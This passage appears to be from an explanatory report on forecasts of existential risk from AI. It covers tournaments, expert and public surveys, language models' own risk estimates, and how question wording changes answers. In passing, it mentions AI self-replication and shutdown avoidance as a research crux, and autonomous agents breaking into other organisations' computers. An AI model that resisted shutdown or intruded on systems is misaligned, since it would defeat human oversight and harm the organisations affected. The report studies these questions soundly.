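Because the organisers couldn't wait until 2100 to award prizes, for distant dates they rewarded participants for predicting what the other participants would forecast, a method known as reciprocal scoring. The participants who did this best gave lower risks than the rest. The top fifth of superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.088%, and the top fifth of AI experts put it at 0.24%. This would favour the sceptics if people who are good at predicting others' opinions are also good at predicting the distant future, which nobody has shown. The top fifth of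 experts was also only five people, and superforecasters had an advantage because many of them know one another and have discussed forecasts for years.

Four months of discussion and the prospect of prize money changed few participants' minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that people look for evidence that confirms their views when they won't soon be shown to be wrong. As this explanation predicts, the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried other people were.

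Participants blamed the format as well. In the comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, one recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast and usually waiting more than a week for a reply. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried than most, complained that the tournament spread the debate over 59 questions, and said he hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

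Later results haven't shown which group to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall on questions that had resolved by mid-2025, and that both had underestimated AI progress.

### Safety leaders and well-known individuals

The highest median in the first table comes from people who work on catastrophic risks. In February 2026, before a meeting on existential security, organisers asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. Among the 59 who agreed to share their answers, the median was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full set from 5% to 95%.

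Much of that 25% is probably for outcomes other than extinction. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which they thought might not make the future bad. Another would not consider humanity disempowered if human preferences still had a major influence on the future. The respondents also had dangers other than misaligned AI in mind. When asked which dangers deserved more effort, 43 chose scenarios in which people use AI to seize power.

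These leaders know the arguments well, but most would not have chosen this work or attended the meeting if they had thought the danger was tiny. People outside the profession who are interested in the subject can also give high estimates. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people at a public event at Harvard gave a mean of 50.5% in answer to a version of Grace and colleagues' first question.

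Journalists and campaigners often quote famous individuals instead of surveys. The estimates in a list that Grey and Segerie published in 2025 range from less than 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, with Yudkowsky above 95%. Even leading experts on the technology disagree widely. LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on neural networks, the technology behind today's AI. The list gives 10–20% for Hinton and 20% for Bengio, at least a thousand times LeCun's figure.

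Such lists are poor evidence of what each person believes. Grey and Segerie's list does not date the individual estimates, and they note that "doom" can mean existential catastrophe, extinction or permanent disempowerment. They give Hinton's figure as 10–20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), published a month later, gives it as 50%. Even survey results can be cited without their full definitions. Grey and Segerie describe the researchers' 14.4% as a risk of extinction, though the question also covered severe disempowerment.

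People's own words are more informative, but they are often vague about the outcome. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Bengio as saying in 2023 that there was a "twenty percent probability that it turns out catastrophic", and Amodei as putting the chance of something going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization" at 10–25%. Neither statement has a deadline, and either could cover disasters that most people survive. Yudkowsky was much clearer in his 2025 book with Soares, where they predict that superintelligence would kill everyone.

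Scott Alexander's estimate is unusual because he explained how he changed it. In *The Extinction Tournament*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten in July 2023, he wrote that he had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33%. He felt some pressure to defer to the tournament's much lower figures, because they came from well-informed people with good incentives. But he found many of the sceptics' arguments weak and lowered his estimate only to 20–25%. Anyone who adopts an expert's figure without hearing the reasons has the same problem of deciding whom to defer to, because equally qualified experts would give very different figures.

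### A search for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again to find out why people disagreed. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* describes an adversarial collaboration, a joint project between people with opposing views. Eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, worked with eleven experts who were very concerned about AI. The project avoided some of the tournament's faults because the group was small and had eight weeks for a single subject. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on it, and the concerned experts a median of 31.

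The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned experts' fell from 25% to 20%. Arguments don't explain all of this small change, since three of the six concerned experts who lowered their estimates attributed this to policymakers and the public paying more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap.

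The participants then looked for cruxes (questions whose answers would change people's minds) that would resolve by 2030. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The sceptics would worry more if such abilities were found, and the concerned experts would be reassured if years of progress passed without them appearing.

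Yet on average, the participants' answers implied that settling this question would shrink the gap between a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, or by around 5%. The reduction is small partly because the gap is measured in percentage points. A sceptic whose estimate rose tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.2%, would have changed their mind dramatically but closed only about one point of a 20-point gap. The figure also covers only questions that would resolve by 2030, and the participants may have missed better ones, so it doesn't show that evidence is useless.

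The two sides wanted different evidence. The concerned experts' best questions were mostly about progress in alignment research, while the sceptics cared more about lethal technologies and real examples of AI seeking power in harmful ways. The attack on Hugging Face in 2026 is closer to what the sceptics asked for than anything available in 2023, though it didn't test whether agents can avoid shutdown. Both sides also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers changed their minds, which could help a new consensus spread or leave everyone waiting for others to change their minds first.

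### Where the disagreement lies

The sceptics in the adversarial collaboration, like the concerned experts, expected AI to become very capable. Their median chance that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of thinking by 2100 was 90%, slightly above the concerned experts' 88%.

In a follow-up survey, the tournament's participants estimated the chance of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters' median rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' from 2% to 6%. So the experts' figure was still six times as high when both groups assumed AGI by 2070, compared with about nine times before. The comparison isn't exact, because the follow-up question didn't specify AI as the cause of extinction. The result fits with the survey of economists, who disagreed much more about how advanced AI would affect growth than about when it would arrive.

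The sceptics and concerned experts disagreed about how often AI would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, how well society would respond, and how soon AI would be far better than people at everything that matters. The median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 among the concerned experts and 2450 among the sceptics.

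The two groups disagreed much less about the next thousand years than about this century. Over the longer period, the concerned experts gave a 40% chance, and the sceptics 30%, to a wider set of bad outcomes that included extinction, the loss of half the population and very low human well-being. Not all the sceptics found their low figures for this century comforting. One wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk".

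People's general outlook affects their estimates too. In the tournament, those who gave higher risks for AI also tended to give higher risks for nuclear war and engineered diseases, a pattern that knowledge of AI alone would not easily explain. Social ties may also contribute, since about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.

### Past technologies or a more intelligent species

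The sceptics started by observing that the world usually changes slowly. People have predicted enormous effects from many technologies and have often been wrong. McCluskey recalls tournament sceptics pointing out that the internet had done less for economic growth than its enthusiasts expected. No technology has ever wiped out humanity, so on this view anyone who says AI will do so this century needs very strong evidence. A chain of plausible arguments is not enough, because such chains have often led people to false conclusions.

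The concerned experts compared AI to a new species. When humans spread around the world, many large mammals died out. If AI becomes much more capable than humans, people could be in the same position. They were also more willing to trust an argument with several steps, which makes sense if nothing in history is similar enough to learn from directly.

A forecaster could give some weight to both comparisons. Suppose the chance of extinction is 0.1% if AI is like earlier technologies and 30% if it is like a more intelligent species. Someone who thinks the first comparison is 90% likely to be right should put the chance of extinction at about 3% (0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 30%). Someone who thinks the two are equally likely to be right should put it at about 15%. These people could agree on every fact about AI and still differ by a factor of five, because they can't tell from history which comparison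 applies.

Both comparisons have weaknesses. Developers design AI, test it and choose which versions to keep, whereas mammoths did none of this with humans. Earlier technologies didn't make plans or break into other companies. Humanity's survival of every technology so far is also weaker evidence than it seems, since nobody would be left to record an exception.

The technology comparison is more useful for forecasting how fast companies will adopt AI than for forecasting what AI agents will do when nobody is directing them. Adoption depends on people and institutions that have changed little. Evidence about how undirected agents behave has to come from the agents themselves, and there was hardly any when most of these people gave their estimates.

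### The answers of 241 language models

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models from 33 developers the first of Grace and colleagues' extinction questions. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 3.5% to 15.8%, compared with 0% to 70% for the human researchers. In 88% of their answers, the models gave loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

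The models' close agreement is less impressive than the same agreement would be among 241 people who had studied the question separately. The models learned from much of the same human writing, which probably includes Grace and colleagues' survey and many articles about it, and developers train them in similar ways to give acceptable answers. In 18% of the explanations, the models mentioned surveys, experts, forecasters or the like. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and plausibly reflect an average of what people have written. Adding them to a survey of experts would therefore count the same human opinions twice.

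The models' estimate of 10% lies between the researchers' median (5%) and mean (16.2%) on this question. The models therefore did not simply repeat the median, which is the best-known result, but they may have blended published figures. Letting the models reason for longer barely changed their estimates, which also fits the idea that they were reproducing a familiar figure instead of working one out.

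This explains less easily why more expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates. The figure for a typical model rose from 7.0% at the lowest prices to 13.2% at the highest. The higher estimates might reflect more knowledge of what AI can do, or just more of the literature on AI risk. Kauk suggests that developers could help to find out which by leaving published estimates out of a model's training data and then asking it the same question.

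## What the public expects and fears

Pollsters usually ask the general public whether they are worried about AI, whether it is moving too fast and whether it will do more harm than good. They seldom ask for a probability. Americans mostly express worry, while people in much of the rest of the world are more hopeful.

### More concerned than excited

*No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compares five recent American polls that asked about AI in different ways, because small changes in wording can shift the answers. It leaves out polls that anyone can sign up for, because their results can be badly wrong. In one such opt-in poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. When the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, put the same question to a randomly recruited panel, 3% agreed.

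| Poll, all in 2026 | Adults | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, June | 3,488 | 52% are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, and 9% more excited than concerned |
| Gallup and Bentley University, May | 3,270 | 9% have a positive view, fewer than have a negative one |
| Quinnipiac University, March | 1,397 | 55% expect AI to do more harm than good, and 34% more good than harm |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | 1,320 | 42% expect a negative effect on the US over ten years, and 17% a positive one |
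| Ipsos, October | 2,545 | 17% call AI "extremely bad" for society, and 2% "extremely good" |

The share with a positive view ranges from 9% to 34%, partly because some pollsters offer a middle answer, which 37% of people chose in Pew's poll. But in all five polls, more people had a negative view than a positive one.

The polls agree less about the trend. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since, despite three years of rapid progress in AI. Gallup (2026) found instead that attitudes improved for two years and then cooled in 2026, especially among young adults.

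### Speed and survival

In late September 2026, the Associated Press and NORC at the University of Chicago asked 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the US. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64% thought it too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow. Pew had asked a similar question in February and let people say they weren't sure. *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (Pew Research Center, 2026) reports that 16% were unsure and 63% still chose "too quickly". So the "too fast" answers don't seem to come from people who have no opinion but feel obliged to pick something.

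The best-known recent figure on extinction comes from a national poll that Quinnipiac University published on 30 September. According to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of respondents were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that "future AI systems could potentially threaten human survival". A quarter were not so concerned or not concerned at all. When people had to choose, 52% worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% worried more about AI agents acting on their own, even though the poll followed a summer of news about agents breaking into other organisations' computers.

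Most people want restraint. In the same poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slows development, and 74% had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Given four options for US companies, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping development of powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an AP-NORC poll in which about eight in ten adults said keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government. Only about half said the same of promoting innovation.

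Most Democrats (76%) and a smaller majority of Republicans (54%) think AI is developing too fast. This gap appears to be new. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. YouGov recruits volunteers, a method Roser distrusts, but this matters less for a change over time than for a single figure. Liberals and conservatives lived through the same advances and incidents, so these alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried. President Trump has opposed slowing AI down, and some people may be basing their view of AI on their view of him.

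### Hope and worry around the world

In 34 of the 37 countries Gallup polled, more adults had positive feelings about AI than negative ones (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Ipsos found a similar pattern in *Global Attitudes on AI 2026*, a survey of 32 countries. People in Asia and Latin America were more excited, and people in Europe and North America were more nervous. American polls are therefore a poor guide to world opinion. *What does the public think about AI*, a review of earlier research, also concludes that people in the US and the UK may be more concerned than optimistic, but cautions against generalising its findings.

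*Americans Fear AI Will Make the World Worse, Love It Anyway* (Gault, 2026) reports that people in wealthy countries with many daily AI users tended to be more afraid for the future. Gallup calls this pattern the "Paradox of the Worried West", since one might expect people to fear AI less when they know it better. The pattern doesn't show that using AI makes people afraid of it, because wealthy countries differ from poorer ones in many other ways. They have more office workers whose jobs AI might take. Their economies have also grown slowly for two decades, whereas people who have seen new technology and rising incomes arrive together may expect the same from AI.

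These explanations are plausible guesses, since the polls show that regions differ but not why. Surveying the same people before and after they start using AI would be a better test of whether using it makes people more afraid than comparing countries. Part of the difference may also come from the samples, because online polls in poorer countries tend to reach people who are richer, more urban and better educated than average.

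### The public and the experts

The best-known direct comparison of public and expert views is the Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025). In the second half of 2024, Pew surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 US-based experts found through AI conferences. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the US over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. For AI's effect on how people do their jobs, the figures were 73% and 23%.

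LEAP's round of April and May 2026 also asked about the next 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute reports these answers:

| | Experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's effect on the US will be positive | 57.5% | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| People will become better at solving problems | 72.7% | 69.8% | 48.6% |
| People will become worse at forming meaningful relationships | 68.4% | 50.9% | 66.7% |

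The public was also less hopeful than experts about people's ability to make difficult decisions. Among the public, 36.9% thought it would improve and 39% thought it would get worse, while 58.3% of experts thought it would improve. Experts were as pessimistic as the public about relationships.

Experts in the two projects gave almost the same answer about the US as a whole, but the gap between experts and the public is 39 percentage points in Pew's surveys and about 15 in LEAP. Landymore's *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* gives Pew's 2026 figure for people who expect a positive effect as 16%, so public opinion has not become more favourable since 2024. The gaps more likely differ because the two projects reached different kinds of people or offered them different answers to choose from. Members of LEAP's public panel have agreed to answer questions about AI month after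 month, and they may be more interested in it than most people.

Experts might be hopeful because they earn their living from AI, or because they know more about what it can do. The superforecasters are evidence against the first explanation, since few of them work in AI and they were even more hopeful. But they are also unusual people, who enjoy hard problems and may be better placed than most to benefit from new tools.

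### Gloomier, but expecting fewer disasters

LEAP's public panel is less hopeful than its experts about AI's overall effect, but the Forecasting Research Institute found that the panel puts the chance of a major AI-driven disaster by 2050 at 35%, compared with the experts' 62%.

People can expect AI to do more good than harm and still expect it to cause a disaster. Most people think aviation has done more good than harm, and they also expect some airliners to crash. An expert can expect AI to cure diseases and, at some point, to cause a deadly power grid failure. Someone else might expect no disaster, but foresee fewer jobs, lonelier teenagers and more fake videos.

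The public also expects AI to improve more slowly. LEAP asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. The median answer was 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2037 among the public. People who think powerful AI is further away have reason to expect fewer disasters from it by 2050, even if they dislike AI.

A negative poll therefore doesn't mean that the public expects catastrophe, and a hopeful expert may still think AI is unsafe.

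### Worry, probability and priority

Roser takes Quinnipiac's 73% to mean that most Americans believe there is a risk that AI could threaten humanity's survival. That is a fair reading, but the figure doesn't show how large they think the risk is. A parent can be very concerned about a house fire while thinking the chance of one is below 1%. The question was also about systems that "could potentially" threaten survival, so respondents needed little reason to say they were somewhat concerned.

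Far fewer people say that extinction is likely. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters from 29 May to 3 June 2026, 27% said humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*). The poll doesn't show what probability these voters meant by "likely". Answers to direct questions about probability also depend a good deal on the format.

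Only 6% of the same voters listed AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters thought extinction from AI likely but didn't list AI, while about 2% thought it likely and did. Expecting extinction seems to make almost no difference to whether voters list AI, since roughly 7% of those who expect it do so, compared with 5 or 6% of everyone else.

Gallup's monthly poll is an even harder test of public concern because it doesn't suggest any answers. It asks about 1,000 Americans by telephone, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" In 2025 about 0.6% named the advance of computers or technology, the category that includes AI. Epoch AI notes that 421 people in a forecasting survey, most of them with some experience in AI, had expected 2%, overestimating how much others would come to share their concern.

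The figure had barely risen by the following autumn. In Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, 1% of respondents named technology in both August and September 2026. The share had rounded to zero from May to July. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration. Only 1% named unemployment, though some of them may have been thinking of AI.

Voters who expect extinction and still rank AI low aren't necessarily being inconsistent. They may think extinction is decades away and have more immediate problems. They may think no politician would do anything useful about it, since 39% of adults in the AP-NORC poll said that neither party could be trusted to handle AI well. Or they may not fully believe what they told the pollster, because calling extinction likely in a survey has no consequences for them. Climate change and terrorism also ranked low,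 at 1% each in September, and few people would conclude that Americans don't care about either.

### Whether talk of extinction distracts people

Some critics of the extinction debate say it draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions, lost privacy and false information. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025).

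In three online experiments, a total of 10,800 people in the US and the UK read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described its present harms or stressed its benefits. They then said how worried they were about various risks. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. Whichever headlines they had read, people were much more worried about present harms than about catastrophe.

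In a YouGov poll, 84% of Americans were concerned about AI's effect on misinformation and 83% about its effect on privacy, while 41% were concerned that it would end the human race.

The experiments answer the objection as far as it concerns what individuals worry about. People can become more concerned about one risk without becoming less concerned about the other. Space on a newspaper's front page and time in a parliamentary committee are more limited. If legislators spent a year on a law against rogue superintelligence, they might put off a law on automated hiring even though their voters cared about both. Researchers would have to follow news coverage, budgets and bills over time to find out whether this happens. Participants in the experiments also saw only a few headlines, which is very different from seeing years of coverage.

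But alarm about extinction might also win votes for a law that makes companies test their models and report accidents, and such a law would help against both kinds of harm.

### What public opinion is evidence of

Few members of the public have studied how AI systems work. Eileen Yam, who works on Pew's surveys, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that roughly a fifth of people choose "not sure" on some questions about AI. The concern that 73% of people express about human survival is therefore little evidence about whether humanity will survive.

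Polls are much better evidence of what risks people will accept than of how large those risks are. An engineer can estimate the chance that a dam will fail, but the people who live below it have a claim to decide what chance is too high. The same applies to AI, which might cure people's diseases and might also kill them. When 86% of Americans say they would accept slower progress in return for independent safety standards, experts can tell them they have misjudged the danger, but not that they are wrong to care more about safety than speed.

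Such answers show people's preferences more clearly than how much they would give up for them. Quinnipiac's question mentioned slower development but not what people might lose from the delay. The CBS poll found that Americans are optimistic about AI's contribution to science, and someone who supports safety standards in general might oppose them if they held back a treatment for her own illness. A more informative poll would have people choose whether to accept a specific delay in return for a specific reduction in risk.

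Polls also help to predict political pressure, which depends more on how highly voters rank AI among other issues than on how much they worry about it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* found that 65% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI, a view that majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents share. But while only 6% of voters put AI among their top two issues, politicians risk little by ignoring this view, and companies with a great deal at stake can lobby hard.

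A serious accident could make AI a priority for voters as quickly as the financial crisis made the economy one. In December 2006, 16% of Americans told Gallup that the country's most important problem was an economic one. By February 2009, in the middle of the crisis, 86% did. If an AI accident happened, most voters would already be inclined to blame AI companies.

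## How wording and selection change the answers

Experts' forecasts, like poll results, depend on how the question is worded and who is asked. Small changes in wording can move a predicted date by decades, and asking a different group of people can raise the estimated risk from a small chance to about 50%.

### Tasks, occupations and years

In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked 1,714 AI researchers when high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) would be feasible, meaning that machines could outdo human workers at every task. They also asked 774 researchers when machines could outdo human workers in every occupation. The table shows the year in which each combined forecast reached a 50% chance, along with the results of two earlier surveys.

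| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Occupations consist of tasks, so the predicted date for machines being able to do every occupation should be no later than the date for every task. In the 2023 survey, however, the date was 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. A journalist could have used either year to report when machines will be able to outdo people at everything.

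Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. Only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the question about all occupations, researchers had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop workers and AI researchers could be automated, and to name a job that would be among the last to become automatable. People who have just thought about a job that is especially hard to automate may well choose a later date for all occupations. Some may also see a job as more than its tasks, though "every task" should cover whatever else the job involves.

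The survey also asked for forecasts in two ways. Half of the researchers received three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and estimated how many years it would take to reach each one. The other half received three periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and estimated the probability for each. The first group's answers gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 17 years, compared with 34 years for the second group.

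One possible reason is that people asked for the year when the chance reaches 10% have to name a year, and may pick one fairly soon, while people asked for the chance within ten years can answer 0%.

The two sets of answers would give dates of about 2040 and 2057 on their own, and the published 2047 combines them. The same pattern appeared in the 2016 survey. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on that survey, explains that the two sets were averaged because earlier studies gave no clear guidance on which was more accurate. That is a reasonable compromise, but if one way of asking is better, averaging makes the forecast worse.

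Changes in forecasts over time are more reliable than the forecast dates, provided the wording stays the same. Even the longer wait of 34 years was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years, so researchers had come to expect HLMI sooner.

### Why AGI dates differ

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a provisional 65% chance (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, 2026). The AI safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median date of 2033 for a 50% chance of AGI. The median LEAP expert said 2050, assuming AGI arrives before 2100.

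Part of this spread comes from definitions. Legg defines "Minimal AGI" as an AI agent that can do the kinds of thinking people typically can. LEAP's much stricter test requires AI to outperform nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

The word "every" makes a large difference to forecasts of AGI. Suppose two forecasters both expect AI to meet the standard in most occupations by 2032 but not to outperform the best psychotherapists until 2050. If one defines AGI by most occupations and the other by every occupation, their dates for AGI will be 18 years apart.

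Legg and the panel may therefore disagree less than it appears from their forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 if it arrives this century. Multiplying by the 80% chance that it does gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Someone could, without contradiction, give Legg's kind of AGI a 65% chance before 2028 and LEAP's kind a 20% chance by 2039.

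Definitions don't explain all the differences between forecasts. HLMI includes physical work and allows no exceptions, so it should take longer than LEAP's AGI, yet the date researchers gave for it in 2023 was three years earlier than the date LEAP experts gave for AGI in 2026. Selection probably makes the safety leaders' dates earlier, because people who expect AGI soon have more reason to make AI safety their career than people who think it is a century away.

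The Institute's summary defines its threshold in two different ways. The main text uses the 90th-percentile professional, while a footnote uses "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

### The trouble with small probabilities

People have much less practice telling a one-in-10,000 chance from a one-in-a-million chance than they do judging the chance of rain or a late train. Ezra Karger, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director, gives an example in *#200*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview. A journalist asked Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, how likely AI was to cause human extinction. Khan said she had to be an optimist and put the chance at about 15%.

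The Institute found a much larger effect when it surveyed 912 college graduates alongside its 2022 tournament. It first asked them for percentages. In a follow-up, it showed people from the same sample ten examples of known probabilities, such as the 1-in-300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning, and asked them to fill in the number in "1 in N". These were the median answers:

| By 2100 | As a percentage | As "1 in N", after the examples |
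|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| Human extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The estimated chance of extinction from AI fell by a factor of 600,000, from 2% to 1 in 30 million. With 8 billion people alive, the first estimate amounts to 160 million expected deaths and the second to about 270. A government that relied on these answers would treat AI as an emergency under the first estimate and ignore it under the second.

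The follow-up changed both the format and the examples, so we can't tell which mattered more. Format alone has some effect. According to *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023), people generally find "1 in 20" riskier than "5%". Someone answering in odds would therefore have to give a smaller probability to express the same feeling of safety. But this effect seems too small to explain a factor of 600,000, so the examples probably mattered more.

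When the Institute removed the least likely example from the list, several people chose the lowest one left. They may have meant only that extinction was as unlikely as anything on the list. But a person who types "2%" may also mean only that the risk is small, so the first set of answers isn't clearly better.

Examples can also raise an estimate. Karger asked his interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, how likely an American was to die from a bee or wasp sting, and she guessed less than one in a million. After he told her the figure for lightning deaths, she changed her answer to one in 70,000, close to the true figure of about one in 50,000. Karger wants to use many such questions with known answers to find out which way of asking gives the most accurate estimates. The results still might not hold for human extinction, which has no past cases to count.

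At the time of the interview, nobody had repeated the experiment with superforecasters or experts. Grace and colleagues accept that the researchers they surveyed might be open to the same effect, though training with numbers may protect them. In an October 2025 reply to critics published by AI Impacts, Katja Grace, who leads the survey, argues that the effect can't explain the researchers' median answer of 5%. Someone who thought the risk was one in a million and felt obliged to enter a whole number would write 0% or 1%. Many researchers also answered 10% or more, and those who had thought most about the subject gave somewhat higher figures. Her argument makes it unlikely that most researchers had a minuscule risk in mind, but only an experiment could show how much examples would change their answers.

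### One question, two audiences

In March 2026 about 180 people came to hear Nate Soares speak at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Before the talk, the organisers asked them a version of the question about extinction or disempowerment. The median AI researcher had answered 5% to the original question in 2023. Soares and the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin report in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* that the median answer before the talk was in the 40% to 60% range among the 89 people who also took the survey afterwards.

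People who attend a talk with that title are likely to be worried already. Before the talk, 93% of those surveyed agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. When other groups were asked the same question in exactly the same words, 70% of American voters agreed in a 2023 poll, and only about 40% of Harvard undergraduates did in a 2024 survey. So there is no sign that Harvard people in general are unusually worried.

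Selection doesn't account for the whole difference in probabilities. The organisers told the audience to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which Grace and colleagues had not done. The audience had to choose one of seven ranges, and the middle one was "roughly a coin flip", a natural choice for anyone with no idea. More than two years had also passed since the researchers answered, and AI had advanced in that time. AI researchers aren't a neutral group either, since people who think AI will probably kill everyone may be less willing to build it.

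Soares spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. Afterwards the median answer was in the 60% to 80% range, and the mean had risen from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most people didn't change their answers, but newcomers to the subject often did.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change, in percentage points |
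|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

The groups started with similar estimates. Only two of the self-described experts changed their answers, too few to show a trend. The study had no comparison group or later follow-up, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Still, if newcomers' estimates can shift by 12 points in an hour, they partly reflect the argument those people heard most recently.

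### The dispute over the researcher survey

The 2023 survey of AI researchers led to headlines that experts saw a 5% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Several scientists criticised the survey in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Grace's October 2025 reply addresses most of their objections and some from elsewhere.

Grace contacted roughly 20,000 researchers, and about 15% took part. She says this is normal, since a review of 199 surveys suggests a rate of about 10% for such a long invitation list, and a similar recent survey got 4%. But nonresponse could still skew the results. If everyone who didn't take part would have put the risk below 5%, fewer than one in ten of the researchers she contacted would put it at 5% or more.

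Grace's better evidence concerns who took part and why. The invitation said the survey was about "the future of AI progress" and didn't mention risk. About 95% of those who answered any question finished the survey, so few can have quit in protest at the questions about extinction. Researchers who had hardly thought about the subject also gave a median of 5%. The known gaps in the sample wouldn't all skew the results in the same direction. Women replied less often than men and expected less extreme outcomes, while people who had studied in Asia also replied less often but gave higher risks. A large distortion therefore seems unlikely. Grace concedes that she can't rule out a smaller one, and suggests paying some people much more than the usual $50 to find out whether reluctant researchers think differently.

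Nearly everyone answered one of the three versions of the questions about extinction, though some critics mistakenly believed that only a small minority had.

Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey and suspects that busy senior people often do the same. But seniority made little difference to the answers. Her complaint that the survey leaves out AI ethics conferences is stronger. Grace and colleagues expanded from two venues to six and found similar opinions in all of them, but the added venues also publish mainly technical research. The 5% is therefore the view of technical researchers, who are only some of the people with expertise in how AI affects society.

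Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading association of AI researchers, read the questions and declined to take part. He objected that some of them assume HLMI will exist. The question about good and bad long-run effects does, but the three about extinction don't, so his objection doesn't apply to the headline figure. He also argued that asking about extinction promotes the idea that AI could cause it. Grace points out that the medians were always 5% or 10%, however she worded the question. But all three versions mention extinction, so they can't show how many researchers would have raised it themselves.

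Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part in the survey and regretted it, because the questions don't say how AI would cause extinction. His criticism is largely right, since Grace herself says it isn't clear which disasters the researchers had in mind, and some wrote about outcomes other than extinction. The headlines about AI wiping out humanity therefore overstated the survey's results.

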